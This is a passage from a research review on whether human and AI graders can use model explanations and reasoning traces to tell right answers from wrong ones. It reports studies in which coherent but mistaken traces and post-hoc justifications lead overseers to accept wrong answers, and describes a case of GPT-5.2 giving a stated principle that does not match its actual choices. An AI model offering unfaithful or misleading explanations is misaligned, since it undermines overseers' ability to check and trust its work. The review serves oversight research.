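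Signs of careful thought are not much better as a guide to whether an answer is correct. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label behaviours in 15,282 traces from 15 small models. Among the text-only models, accuracy was 14 points lower when a trace expressed uncertainty and 12 points higher when it included self-correction. It differed by only one point when a trace considered alternatives.

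One model also answered each of 250 mathematics problems eight times, which controls for differences in difficulty between problems. In the version trained to reason at length, self-correction was still associated with correct answers (27 points), while expressed uncertainty was barely related to correctness.

In these text models, confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning was among the behaviours most strongly linked to right answers. Accuracy was 99.6 per cent when GPT-4o labelled the two as matching and 20.0 per cent when it did not. But GPT-4o had the correct answers while labelling, so it may have judged confidence to be justified largely because the answer was right. A grader without the answers would not necessarily find the same gap.

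Expressions of doubt are more informative about individual steps than about final answers. In the traces Lee and colleagues studied, 78 per cent of the steps a model later endorsed were correct, compared with 46 per cent of those it later rejected. A model can recover after rejecting a bad step, so its doubt may point to a real error even when the final answer is right.

### Valid arguments that are not faithful

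All of this evidence concerns validity, or something close to it. A valid argument can still be unfaithful to how the model reached its answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure faithfulness by how well an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. The observer, which is another model, sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answer to a slightly different question, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation provides:

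normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, they remove a third of its errors, and the score is 33 per cent.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on health, business and ethics, scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, so the explanations were informative about the models' behaviour. Scores were only 2 to 4 points lower when the researchers substituted an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, so most of this information did not depend on a model describing itself. About 5 to 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction.

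In one of the misleading cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, explaining that when the numbers were equal it would avoid intervening. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the four men. The stated principle is a reasonable argument for the first choice, but GPT-5.2 cannot have based both choices on it.

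A sound argument that doesn't describe how the model reached its answer misleads a grader more about the model's next answer than about this one. A sound proof is right however the model found it. But a doctor may accept a diagnosis partly because they believe the model weighed the evidence as described. If the model relied on something it left out, the doctor has less reason to trust the diagnosis, even if every sentence in the explanation is true.

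In an online summary of their paper, Mayne and colleagues distinguish whether an explanation describes the model's reasoning from whether writing it helped to produce the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) studied the second question in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. They restarted a small model 50 times from each step of its reasoning to estimate the probability that it would reach its original answer. They counted a step as consequential if it changed that probability by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote, in almost the same words, that it might have made a mistake. The first remark had no effect, while the second raised the probability from about 52 to 94 per cent.

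Readers could not reliably tell from the text which steps mattered. The best untrained AI judge scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements. Judges trained for the task reached about half of that maximum on wrong answers, but only 10 to 20 per cent of it on right ones.

A model can also reason at length when its answer is settled. Du and colleagues asked the model to judge who was in the wrong in 100 everyday disputes, and 58 per cent of its responses contained at least one consequential step. When the question included a suggested answer, the model agreed with it 95 per cent of the time, and only 15 per cent of its responses contained such a step.

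A grader checking a proof does not need to know which steps influenced the model, because every step must be true either way. But someone who wants to know why the model gave its answer, such as whether a suggestion in the prompt decided it, cannot rely on the written explanation in the same way.

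## What human graders learn from explanations

Sound reasoning nearly always leads to a right answer, so a grader who could recognise it would know which answers were safe to accept. Premise 3 is that graders can tell a sound explanation from one that is merely plausible. Researchers usually test this indirectly, by showing people right and wrong answers with or without explanations and counting how many of each they accept. If people can recognise sound explanations, seeing explanations should raise their discriminability (d'), not just their acceptance rate.

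### Exam problems the graders could not solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) ran such a test in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from a hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but could seldom solve the problem themselves. Each judged eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and lost 25 cents of a bonus for every misjudgement.

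Of five groups of 25 people, one saw only the problem and the answer. Each of the others also saw either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of it, a post-hoc justification that another model had written for the answer, or a pair of arguments for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
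| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Post-hoc justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 |

The d' values are calculated from the rates at which people accepted right and wrong answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and post-hoc justifications are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the paired arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not support this, at least for traces. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points (from 60.9 to 76.0 per cent in a second table) and did not change acceptance of wrong answers. Text that was only persuasive would have raised both. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which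 the paper calls "false trust", was highest for people who saw no explanation. "Persuasive but not informative" fits post-hoc justifications slightly better, because they raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points, but they also raised acceptance of right answers by 14.

The study is too small to show that traces help, either. Each group gave about 200 verdicts, half of them on right answers. If the verdicts were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the effect of traces would run from +2 to +28 points on right answers and from −14 to +14 on wrong ones. The gap between the two effects determines whether people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and its interval would run from −4 to +34 points. The true uncertainty is larger, because each person gave eight verdicts and half of all the verdicts concerned the same four problems.

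A later analysis in the paper gives more reason for concern. After each verdict, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The percentages in the paper correspond to these counts for reasoning traces:

| Participant's rating of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
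| Not helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

Participants who found a trace helpful accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong. Those who did not find it helpful doubted more answers, and most of the answers they doubted were wrong. Feeling that they had understood was a poor guide to whether an answer was right, since participants reported it for 62 per cent of right answers and 51 per cent of wrong ones. However, they rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had just accepted its answer.

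Participants rated post-hoc justifications helpful most often (83 per cent of the time) and traces least often (56.5 per cent). The justifications therefore gave people the strongest sense of how the AI had reasoned, even though a different model wrote them without access to the way R1 reached its answer.

### Explanations that mostly increase agreement

Larger studies have found that explanations make people accept more answers, both right and wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no style trivia questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. For each question, the researchers had asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct, so all of Theta's explanations were post-hoc justifications.

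When Theta gave no sources, explanations raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2 to 78.2 per cent and of wrong answers from 78.2 to 82.8 per cent. Participants accepted wrong answers more often because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong. In this setting, acceptance was weak evidence that an answer was wrong, with or without an explanation. Explanations also made people more confident and less curious. When Theta was wrong, 65 per cent of participants who saw a bare answer said they would probably ask a follow-up question, compared with 28 per cent of those who saw an explanation.

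Bansal and colleagues found this pattern in 2021, before chatbots became common. Explanations increased people's agreement with an AI's recommendations whether or not the recommendations were correct. Palod and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues in which people who read a language model's default explanations overestimated its accuracy. Length may add to the effect, since psychologists have found that people favour longer and more detailed explanations.

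A later experiment more precisely separated how explanations affect people's responses to right and wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of used cars whether the prices in German listings were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave advice on each car, and the researchers chose the 64 listings so that 75 per cent of the advice was right. Explanations raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

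Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about 3 percentage points, mainly because people agreed more often with a system that was usually right. Their sensitivity (d') rose only from 0.27 to 0.35, and the effect on agreement did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the explanations described how the system had reached its advice but added no evidence about the car. Participants could already see the photographs, the mileage and the price.

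The same experiment shows that people can mistake agreement for evidence. Some participants saw two further verdicts from GPT-5.1, one based on the photographs and one on the written specifications. When the two verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8 to 80.0 per cent and of wrong advice from 62.5 to 75.0 per cent. When they disagreed, showing them made no difference to what people did. But agreement did not predict whether the advice was right, because it was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed.

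People do notice some flaws. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at just under half. Participants still accepted 69.7 per cent of the answers that these explanations refuted, compared with 83.3 per cent of wrong answers with consistent explanations. Kim and colleagues did not introduce the contradictions deliberately, so other differences between those three questions and the rest could explain part of the gap.

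### Arguments for and against an answer

If one-sided explanations make people too ready to agree, showing them arguments both for and against the answer might correct this. In the exam study, these paired arguments reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 7 points and raised acceptance of right ones by 7. People who saw them were right 60.4 per cent of the time, the same as people who saw reasoning traces, but were less inclined to accept answers (a criterion of about −0.19, compared with −0.39 for traces). Paired arguments would therefore be the better choice where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

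Some of the arguments against an answer were weak. For one integral, R1 had correctly answered π²/4 − 2. The argument against it listed possible mistakes, such as getting −1 instead of 1 in a later step, which would have given π²/4 + 2. A model asked to criticise an answer can find a real fault if the answer is wrong, but has to invent one if it is right. A reader who can tell real faults from invented ones could learn a lot from the difference, but other readers would just have two plausible texts.

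Other tests of two-sided arguments have had weak results. In a preliminary experiment reported in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 192 people answered difficult two-option questions while chatting with GPT-3.5. Those who also saw the model's arguments for both options got 73 per cent right, and the others got 69 per cent. The model alone got 75 per cent, so on average people in both groups would have done at least as well by copying it.

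Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used questions from eight sources, including graduate-level science, long stories and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. On the 122 test questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, slightly above the model's 37.7 per cent. It rose by 17.4 points where the model's own answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, but only the first of these two gains was statistically significant.

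Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance. In their results, the help was uneven, but on questions the model got wrong, people were no less accurate than they had been without help, perhaps because they had already done so badly on them. The second answer gave participants a chance to correct the model, but they made little use of it, tending to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second even when the second was correct.

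### Evidence without a verdict

A grader can also see the material behind an answer without the AI's conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). People judged whether sentences written by Gemini models were factually accurate, and could search the web themselves. An AI assistant had already checked each sentence by searching, selecting quotations, reasoning about them and giving a verdict with a confidence level. The researchers compared ten groups, averaging 72 people each, who saw different parts of this output or none of it.

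The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, and its verdicts on these were right only 60.5 per cent of the time. A person's judgement is most needed in such cases, but the assistant is also most likely to mislead them there.

Only one display helped people when the assistant was right without hurting them when it was wrong. It showed the search results and selected quotations but not the assistant's reasoning or verdict. When the assistant was right, people's accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent. When it was wrong, their accuracy went from 61.5 to 64.0 per cent, which could easily be chance. The full output raised accuracy further, to 84 per cent or higher, when the assistant was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

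Showing people only the assistant's verdict did not significantly reduce their accuracy on sentences the assistant had misjudged. Their accuracy fell when they also saw the assistant's reasoning or its confidence. Search results without selected quotations made no difference, and neither did a short debate in which the assistant argued for both verdicts.

Jain and colleagues point out that a wrong verdict can rest on accurate quotations. If the assistant found the right web page but misread it, a person who sees only the quotation may still read it correctly, while a person who also sees the assistant's reasoning is exposed to the misreading.

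By a later round, the same pool of raters' unassisted accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. Quotations no longer helped them, and a display that included the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate overall.

Easy access to evidence may also reduce the harm that explanations do. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people saw an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, they could click to open two source documents, and then either used the AI's verdict or chose to do more research. They used the verdict 73.4 per cent of the time when it was right and 35.7 per cent when it was wrong. These rates did not differ significantly between people who read an explanation of the verdict, those who read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and those who got neither.

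Explanations led people to read less. Without one, 83 per cent opened all the documents, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups with explanations. Most people were willing to read the evidence when it was on the same screen. But Theta's sources were links to outside websites, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one.

Even so, when Theta gave sources but no explanation, people accepted right answers 6 percentage points more often, and wrong ones 10 points less often, than when it gave bare answers. Kim and colleagues had checked that the linked pages were real and relevant, and found that they tended to be accurate, so a reader who followed a link could often discover that Theta was wrong. Adding an explanation undid most of this benefit, raising acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2 to 76.9 per cent.

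### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

People can also appear to be good overseers without judging explanations at all. In Anthropic's 2022 paper on scalable oversight, people who discussed exam questions with a language model did better than the model alone or people without help. The paper suggested that participants succeeded partly by questioning the model closely. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and proposed that some of the gain could have come from a simpler strategy of answering the questions one knows and copying the model's answers to the others.

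A person working with a model can score well above either alone without using the model's explanations. Suppose the person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 60, for an expected score of 55. The model gets 70 per cent right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the 60, the pair scores 40 + 42 = 82. But the person has accepted all 18 of the model's wrong answers on those 60 questions, and would have done so whatever the explanations said.

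Now suppose a better model makes only five mistakes, all on questions the person cannot answer. The person catches none of them, so the pair scores 95, the same as the model alone. The strategy stops providing oversight once people have to judge answers they could not have produced themselves.

The transcripts fit this account but do not prove it. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and did best when they sent none. Hard questions could produce the same pattern, because people would ask more about them and still get more of them wrong. On a second task, about stories too long to read in the time allowed, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy. Participants could rarely have known those answers in advance, so the strategy would have helped little.

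More recent results suggest that this strategy has few mistakes left to catch. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini was wrong and people were right on only 8.9 per cent of the questions. The best rule for choosing between their answers raised accuracy from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent. Jain and colleagues did better on fact-checking because their assistant's confidence predicted its errors well. They sent only the low-confidence sentences to people who had the quotations and took a majority vote, which raised accuracy from 87.7 to 91.3 per cent.

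In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues studied people who could not answer the questions themselves but had time to investigate. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants read GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of research questions from GPT-4.

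GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent of the questions. Participants were right on 74 per cent without the research questions and 73 per cent with them, so they would have done slightly better by accepting all of its answers. They did learn something from their research, because their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose less when it was wrong than when it was right, but it rose in both cases.

Many participants became surer of GPT-4's answer when they found nothing that contradicted it, although a layperson could easily miss a legal exception that decided the case. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". For the twelve wrong answers, experts judged that on average only 39 per cent of the suggested research questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

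### What the grader already knows

The table below compares the main experiments by change in acceptance, in percentage points. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, acceptance means that a person reached the same verdict as the assistant without being able to see the assistant's verdict.

| What participants received | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' without | d' with |
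|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace (Palod and colleagues) | +14.6 | −0.2 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Arguments for and against (Palod and colleagues) | +7.3 | −7.3 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Post-hoc justification (Kim and colleagues) | +11.0 | +4.6 | −0.33 | −0.17 |
| Sources only (Kim and colleagues) | +6.2 | −10.0 | −0.33 | 0.15 |
| Explanation of advice (Mishra and colleagues) | +4.7 | +2.3 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
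| Explanation of verdict (Warren and colleagues) | +3.3 | +4.0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 | −2.5 | 0.85 | 1.18 |

Acceptance of right answers rose in every row. Acceptance of wrong answers fell mainly where people received something that could contradict the answer, such as a counterargument, a source or a quotation, and rose where the added text only argued for the answer. Results for reasoning traces fall in between, possibly because a trace contains doubts and abandoned attempts as well as support. Several of these changes are small enough to be due to chance, and the studies differ in much besides the explanations, so the pattern is not yet established and needs further testing.

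Contradicting material is useful only to someone who can assess it, which makes the grader's own knowledge the most likely reason for the remaining differences. Palod and colleagues asked participants before each answer whether they could solve the problem, and report how often their verdicts were then correct:

| Participant's own assessment | Answer only | With reasoning trace | With arguments for and against |
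|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 80.0% | 63.6% | 61.5% |
| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Cannot solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 56.7% |

People who knew the answer didn't need an explanation, and may have done worse with one. The others were close to guessing without an explanation and gained 10 to 17 points with one. The exact figures are unreliable because dividing 200 verdicts three ways leaves small groups. But the pattern is plausible for people who had studied the subjects at school and could check a line of algebra they wouldn't have thought of themselves.

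The freelancers who researched law and surgery had much less basis for judging the answers. Most could not have told whether an exception to the hearsay rule applied, even after reading about it, so their best guide was the statement that GPT-4 was usually right. Deferring to GPT-4 was reasonable, because someone who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones does best by following the base rate, but it did not help catch GPT-4's errors.

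Knowledge also partly protects people from bad advice. In the used-car study, participants who knew more about cars were more likely to override the system when it was wrong. The crowdworkers in Google DeepMind's study benefited less from the assistant's quotations after practice, probably because they could now find such evidence themselves. The assistant's full output could still mislead them.

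The effort needed to check an answer also seems to matter. Xu and colleagues found that the model's suggestions helped most when they made an answer quicker to verify, for instance by turning a question about a long story into a specific claim a reader could look for in the text. On tedious tasks, some participants accepted the suggestion without checking it, and wrong suggestions led them away from answers they might have found by reading carefully.

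## What AI graders learn from explanations

Developers increasingly leave grading to AI models, so premise 3, that graders can tell a sound explanation from a plausible one, has to hold for these models too. In three recent experiments, explanations usually had more effect on how readily the models accepted answers than on how well they told right answers from wrong ones. Some models accepted more answers when they saw an explanation, and others accepted fewer.

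### Short explanations of answers about images

Cai and colleagues tested 14 models as judges of answers to questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to mislead models. The judges had no answer key and rated each answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". Only the explanations attached to the 180 answers varied. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers, the plain justifications and the reasoning traces, which were only 80 to 100 words long.

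A plain justification lowered the average rejection rate from 42.4 to 29.7 per cent for wrong answers and from 23.3 to 12.6 per cent for right ones. The table below shows these results as acceptance rates. A negative change in c means the judges became more lenient.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Change in c | Change in d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.7% | 57.6% | – | – |
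| Plain justification | 87.4% | 70.3% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Reasoning trace | 88.3% | 71.4% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Empty text | 74.9% | 54.5% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Trace for a different question | 46.0% | 25.5% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

Justifications and traces made the judges more lenient towards both right and wrong answers, but average d' did not clearly change. The 95 per cent interval for the effect of plain justifications on d' runs from −0.16 to +0.26. A substantial gain or loss is still possible, because the average acceptance rates without explanations imply a d' of only about 0.5. Explanations that GPT-5.4 mini wrote to be persuasive made the judges no more lenient than plain justifications did.

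When judges saw a plain justification, their acceptance became weaker evidence that an answer was right (the likelihood ratio fell from about 1.33 to 1.24), while their rejection became stronger evidence that it was wrong (the ratio rose from about 1.8 to 2.4). Raw accuracy dropped by less than 2 points, because the judges accepted more right answers, which nearly made up for the additional wrong answers they accepted. If 90 per cent of the answers had been right, as in the earlier 1,000-answer example, the same acceptance rates would have raised accuracy from 73 to 82 per cent.

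After seeing a plausible explanation, judges accepted 36 to 39 per cent of the wrong answers they had previously called "definitely incorrect". Some of these reversals are noise, since the judges also accepted 10 per cent of such answers when the added text was empty.

Adding an explanation raised the ratings of wrong answers more when the answer and explanation formed one continuous response, which is how chatbots usually present them. In that format, six judges rated wrong answers 20 to 23 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with about 14 points higher when the answer and explanation were in separate fields.

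### What the judges respond to

The last two rows of the table are controls. The empty text was a stock paragraph about examining the image carefully, with no details from the image itself. It made judges slightly stricter, so explanatory text alone did not make them lenient. They accepted more answers only when the text gave specific support for the answer.

The mismatched trace came from another question in the same field, so it had no bearing on whether the answer was right. Yet all 14 judges became stricter, and on average they rejected more than half of the right answers. This suggests they were partly grading how well the explanation fitted the answer, though their task was to grade how well the answer fitted the image. They also used the image. When Cai and colleagues replaced it with a blank one for 11 judges, d' fell in 40 of the 44 combinations of judge and explanation type.

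Two of the 14 judges did not become more lenient when shown a justification. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5 per cent of wrong answers without an explanation and 67.7 per cent with a plain justification. Its criterion rose by the same small amount when the added text was empty, so the support in the justifications seems to have had no effect on this judge. It was the best of the 14 at this task, with a d' of about 1.6 without explanations.

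The other exception, GPT-5.6 Luna, was among the worst, with a d' of about 0.2. Its d' rose by 0.50 with plain justifications and by 0.22 with reasoning traces. But it also rose by 0.29 with the empty text, which contains no information about the answer, so Luna may not have learned much from the content of the explanations. The gain of 0.50 came from rejecting ten more wrong answers and five fewer right answers, a change that one judge in 14 could show by chance. On a second set of questions, about objects in everyday scenes, Luna did become more lenient.

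Persuasive explanations can mislead judges even on questions the judges can answer. On 70 easy questions, the judges' own answers were right 93 per cent of the time. They rejected 84 per cent of deliberately wrong answers when the answers came with no explanation, but only 77 per cent when they came with a persuasive one.

Most of these verdicts came from models with reasoning turned off or set to its lowest level, which probably made them easier to mislead. When six open-weight judges had to reason step by step before giving a verdict, a plain justification still raised their ratings of wrong answers by 11.5 points out of 100, compared with 14.1 points when they didn't.

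### Full reasoning traces on factual questions

Traces from reasoning models are much longer than these 100-word explanations and include doubts and second thoughts. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested whether judges do better when they can read such traces. A judge saw a question and another model's answer, with or without the trace behind it. With no reasoning of its own, the judge had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. Here, "certain" counts as accepting the answer.

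The table covers factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Tu and colleagues report errors as shares of all answers, so the acceptance rates and d' values below are calculated from their figures. Each cell gives the result without the trace, then with it.

| Judge | Model that answered | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 1.02 → 0.65 |
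| GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B | 89% → 83% | 30% → 29% | 1.73 → 1.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% | 1.49 → 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-8B | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 1.88 → 1.59 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94% → 97% | 17% → 87% | 2.50 → 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 92% → 78% | 12% → 63% | 2.59 → 0.42 |

Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered only 23 per cent of the questions correctly. When it judged these answers without seeing the trace, 34 per cent of those it accepted were right, so its acceptances were slightly informative. When it saw the trace, it accepted nearly every answer, and 25 per cent of those it accepted were right.

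Tu and colleagues suggest that traces mislead weak judges because a trace can be coherent even when it starts from a mistake. One question was about the identity of the woman in Green Day's "21 Guns" video. The trace started with the wrong album for the song, continued with a consistent story about a fan who had taken part in the filming, and ended with the wrong name. The later steps did not contradict the first, so they would not have exposed the mistake to a judge unfamiliar with the band's albums.

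Strong judges could sometimes find evidence in a trace that its answer was wrong. In an example about when Toyota came to the United States, the trace's final answer was 1958, but the trace also included the correct answer, 1957, as a date some sources might give.

On the Qwen3-8B answers, traces raised DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy as a judge from 63 to 76 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 76 to 84 per cent. Because 77 per cent of these answers were wrong, a judge could become more accurate simply by being stricter. Both judges became much stricter (c rose by about 0.65 for DeepSeek and 1.0 for Claude), while their d' fell slightly, which could be chance because only 116 answers were right. Tu and colleagues take the accuracy gains as a sign that strong judges can use traces as evidence, but the results do not show that traces helped these judges separate right answers from wrong ones.

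Because Claude was stricter with traces, the answers it accepted were more likely to be right: 69 per cent were, compared with 49 per cent without traces. But it also rejected 44 per cent of right answers, up from 9 per cent.

The strong judges' strictness also depended on which model had written the trace. On answers from the slightly larger Qwen3-14B, traces hardly changed DeepSeek's verdicts, and GPT-4o accepted more wrong answers with them than without. Traces from DeepSeek-V3.1 misled the strong judges most. GPT-4o accepted 87 per cent of wrong answers when it saw them, up from 17 per cent, and both judges lost most of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's traces looked plausible and well structured even when the answers were wrong.

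*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect across 15 models that each wrote and judged solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 per cent of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 per cent of those by the more capable Qwen3-32B. Weaker models more often made visible errors, such as contradicting themselves. Stronger ones tended to make a mistake early, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

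### How much coherence matters

To find out what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements into each trace, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days, without changing the argument for the answer. When the statements came at the start, Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 91 to 61 per cent and GPT-4o's from 49 to 18 per cent. The rates fell only to 86 and 39 per cent when the statements came at the end.

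The result resembles the one for mismatched traces. Judges, including strong ones, seem to treat a break in coherence as evidence against an answer. That can be reasonable, because incoherent reasoning is often worse, but it means judges can miss errors in coherent traces. These acceptance rates combine right and wrong answers, so they cannot show whether the insertions changed how well the judges told the two apart.

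### Factual questions and mathematics

Traces appeared to help weak judges with mathematics. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers to school-level word problems, seeing the trace raised its accuracy from 75 to 95 per cent, but it also accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12. Accepting nearly everything was a good strategy because 94 per cent of the answers were right.

On a set of harder competition problems with 70 right and 70 wrong answers, the same leniency made it less accurate:

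| Judge | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 70) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62 → 70 | 37 → 59 | 68% → 58% |
| GPT-4o | 65 → 62 | 1 → 6 | 96% → 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68 → 55 | 49 → 38 | 64% → 62% |

The base rate of correct answers therefore explains most of the apparent difference between facts and mathematics for weak judges. Claude became stricter on both kinds of question, but being stricter no longer improved its accuracy when half the answers were right.

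Traces might still be more useful in mathematics, because they contain steps that a judge can check. A trace for a factual question often comes down to a recalled claim, which the judge may not have the knowledge to check. The judges in this experiment had little chance to benefit from mathematical traces, because they had to reply at once and could not work through the steps.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some support for the idea that models can check mathematics they cannot do. Three models wrote solutions to very hard problems and then judged their own steps. On most problems, they judged more steps correctly than they had got right when writing them. But a model can easily achieve this when its solutions are poor. If only 30 per cent of its steps were right, it could judge 70 per cent of them correctly by rejecting them all.

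### Longer accounts of checking

Chen and colleagues found that five judges shifted towards rejection. Each of the 19 tasks asked for a restaurant that met several requirements, such as good food, good service and a low price. An AI assistant recommended a restaurant that either met them all or failed exactly one. The judges also saw short customer reviews, and when the restaurant failed a requirement, one of the reviews always exposed it.

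The recommendation came with either no account of how the assistant had reached it, a four-step summary, or a detailed account that went through each requirement. A fourth version added that the assistant had rechecked one particular requirement and confirmed it was met. This claim was false whenever the recommendation was wrong, because wrong recommendations broke that requirement. A template produced all the accounts, so more detail did not indicate better work.

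The study covers 4,551 judgements. The table gives the half in which the reviews did not name the restaurant. It reverses the paper's signs for c, so a higher c means a stricter judge.

| Account of checking | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 1% | 2.42 | +0.94 |
| Summary | 50% | 1% | 2.25 | +1.12 |
| Detailed | 40% | 0% | 2.66 | +1.59 |
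| Detailed, with the extra claim | 40% | 0% | 2.68 | +1.58 |

The judges caught at least 99 per cent of the errors whichever explanation they read, and in 98 per cent of those cases they named the requirement that the restaurant had broken. They were not misled even when the explanation included a false claim that this requirement had been checked. But longer explanations led them to reject more correct recommendations. Qwen3-Next-80B's false rejection rate rose the most, from 58 to 96 per cent. The rates for the two Claude Opus models rose much less, from 22 to 30 per cent and from 26 to 37 per cent, and their trend could be due to chance.

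The d' values are less informative than they look. Without an explanation, the judges missed about four errors in 285, and with a detailed one they missed none. Because these rates are so close to zero, the whole rise in d' comes from those four errors and the standard correction for small samples. The acceptance rates are a better guide to the tradeoff. In 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong, a detailed explanation would prevent about 7 mistaken acceptances and cause about 105 mistaken rejections. It would be worthwhile only if a mistaken acceptance were at least 15 times as bad as a mistaken rejection.

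Part of the problem was that the reviews were shown without restaurant names, so a judge could not tell whether a complaint about prices concerned the recommended restaurant or another one. About 60 per cent of the reasons judges gave for false rejections mentioned this. When Chen and colleagues labelled each review with its restaurant, that reason disappeared and Qwen3-Next-80B's false rejections under the longest account fell from 96 to 65 per cent. False rejections still rose with the length of the account in the same three judges, for example from 5 to 30 per cent in Gemma 3 27B.

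The judges' stated reasons may not fully explain why they rejected correct work. Labelling removed roughly 355 rejections in which judges cited unclear reviews, but total rejections fell by only 250. Rejections made because no review confirmed a requirement rose from about 65 to 164. Some judges may have been inclined to reject these recommendations anyway and found another reason.

### Why explanations made some judges lenient and others strict

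The results could differ because the judges had different evidence, received different instructions or differed in ability. Researchers can test each of these possibilities, and existing results already rule out some simple versions of them.

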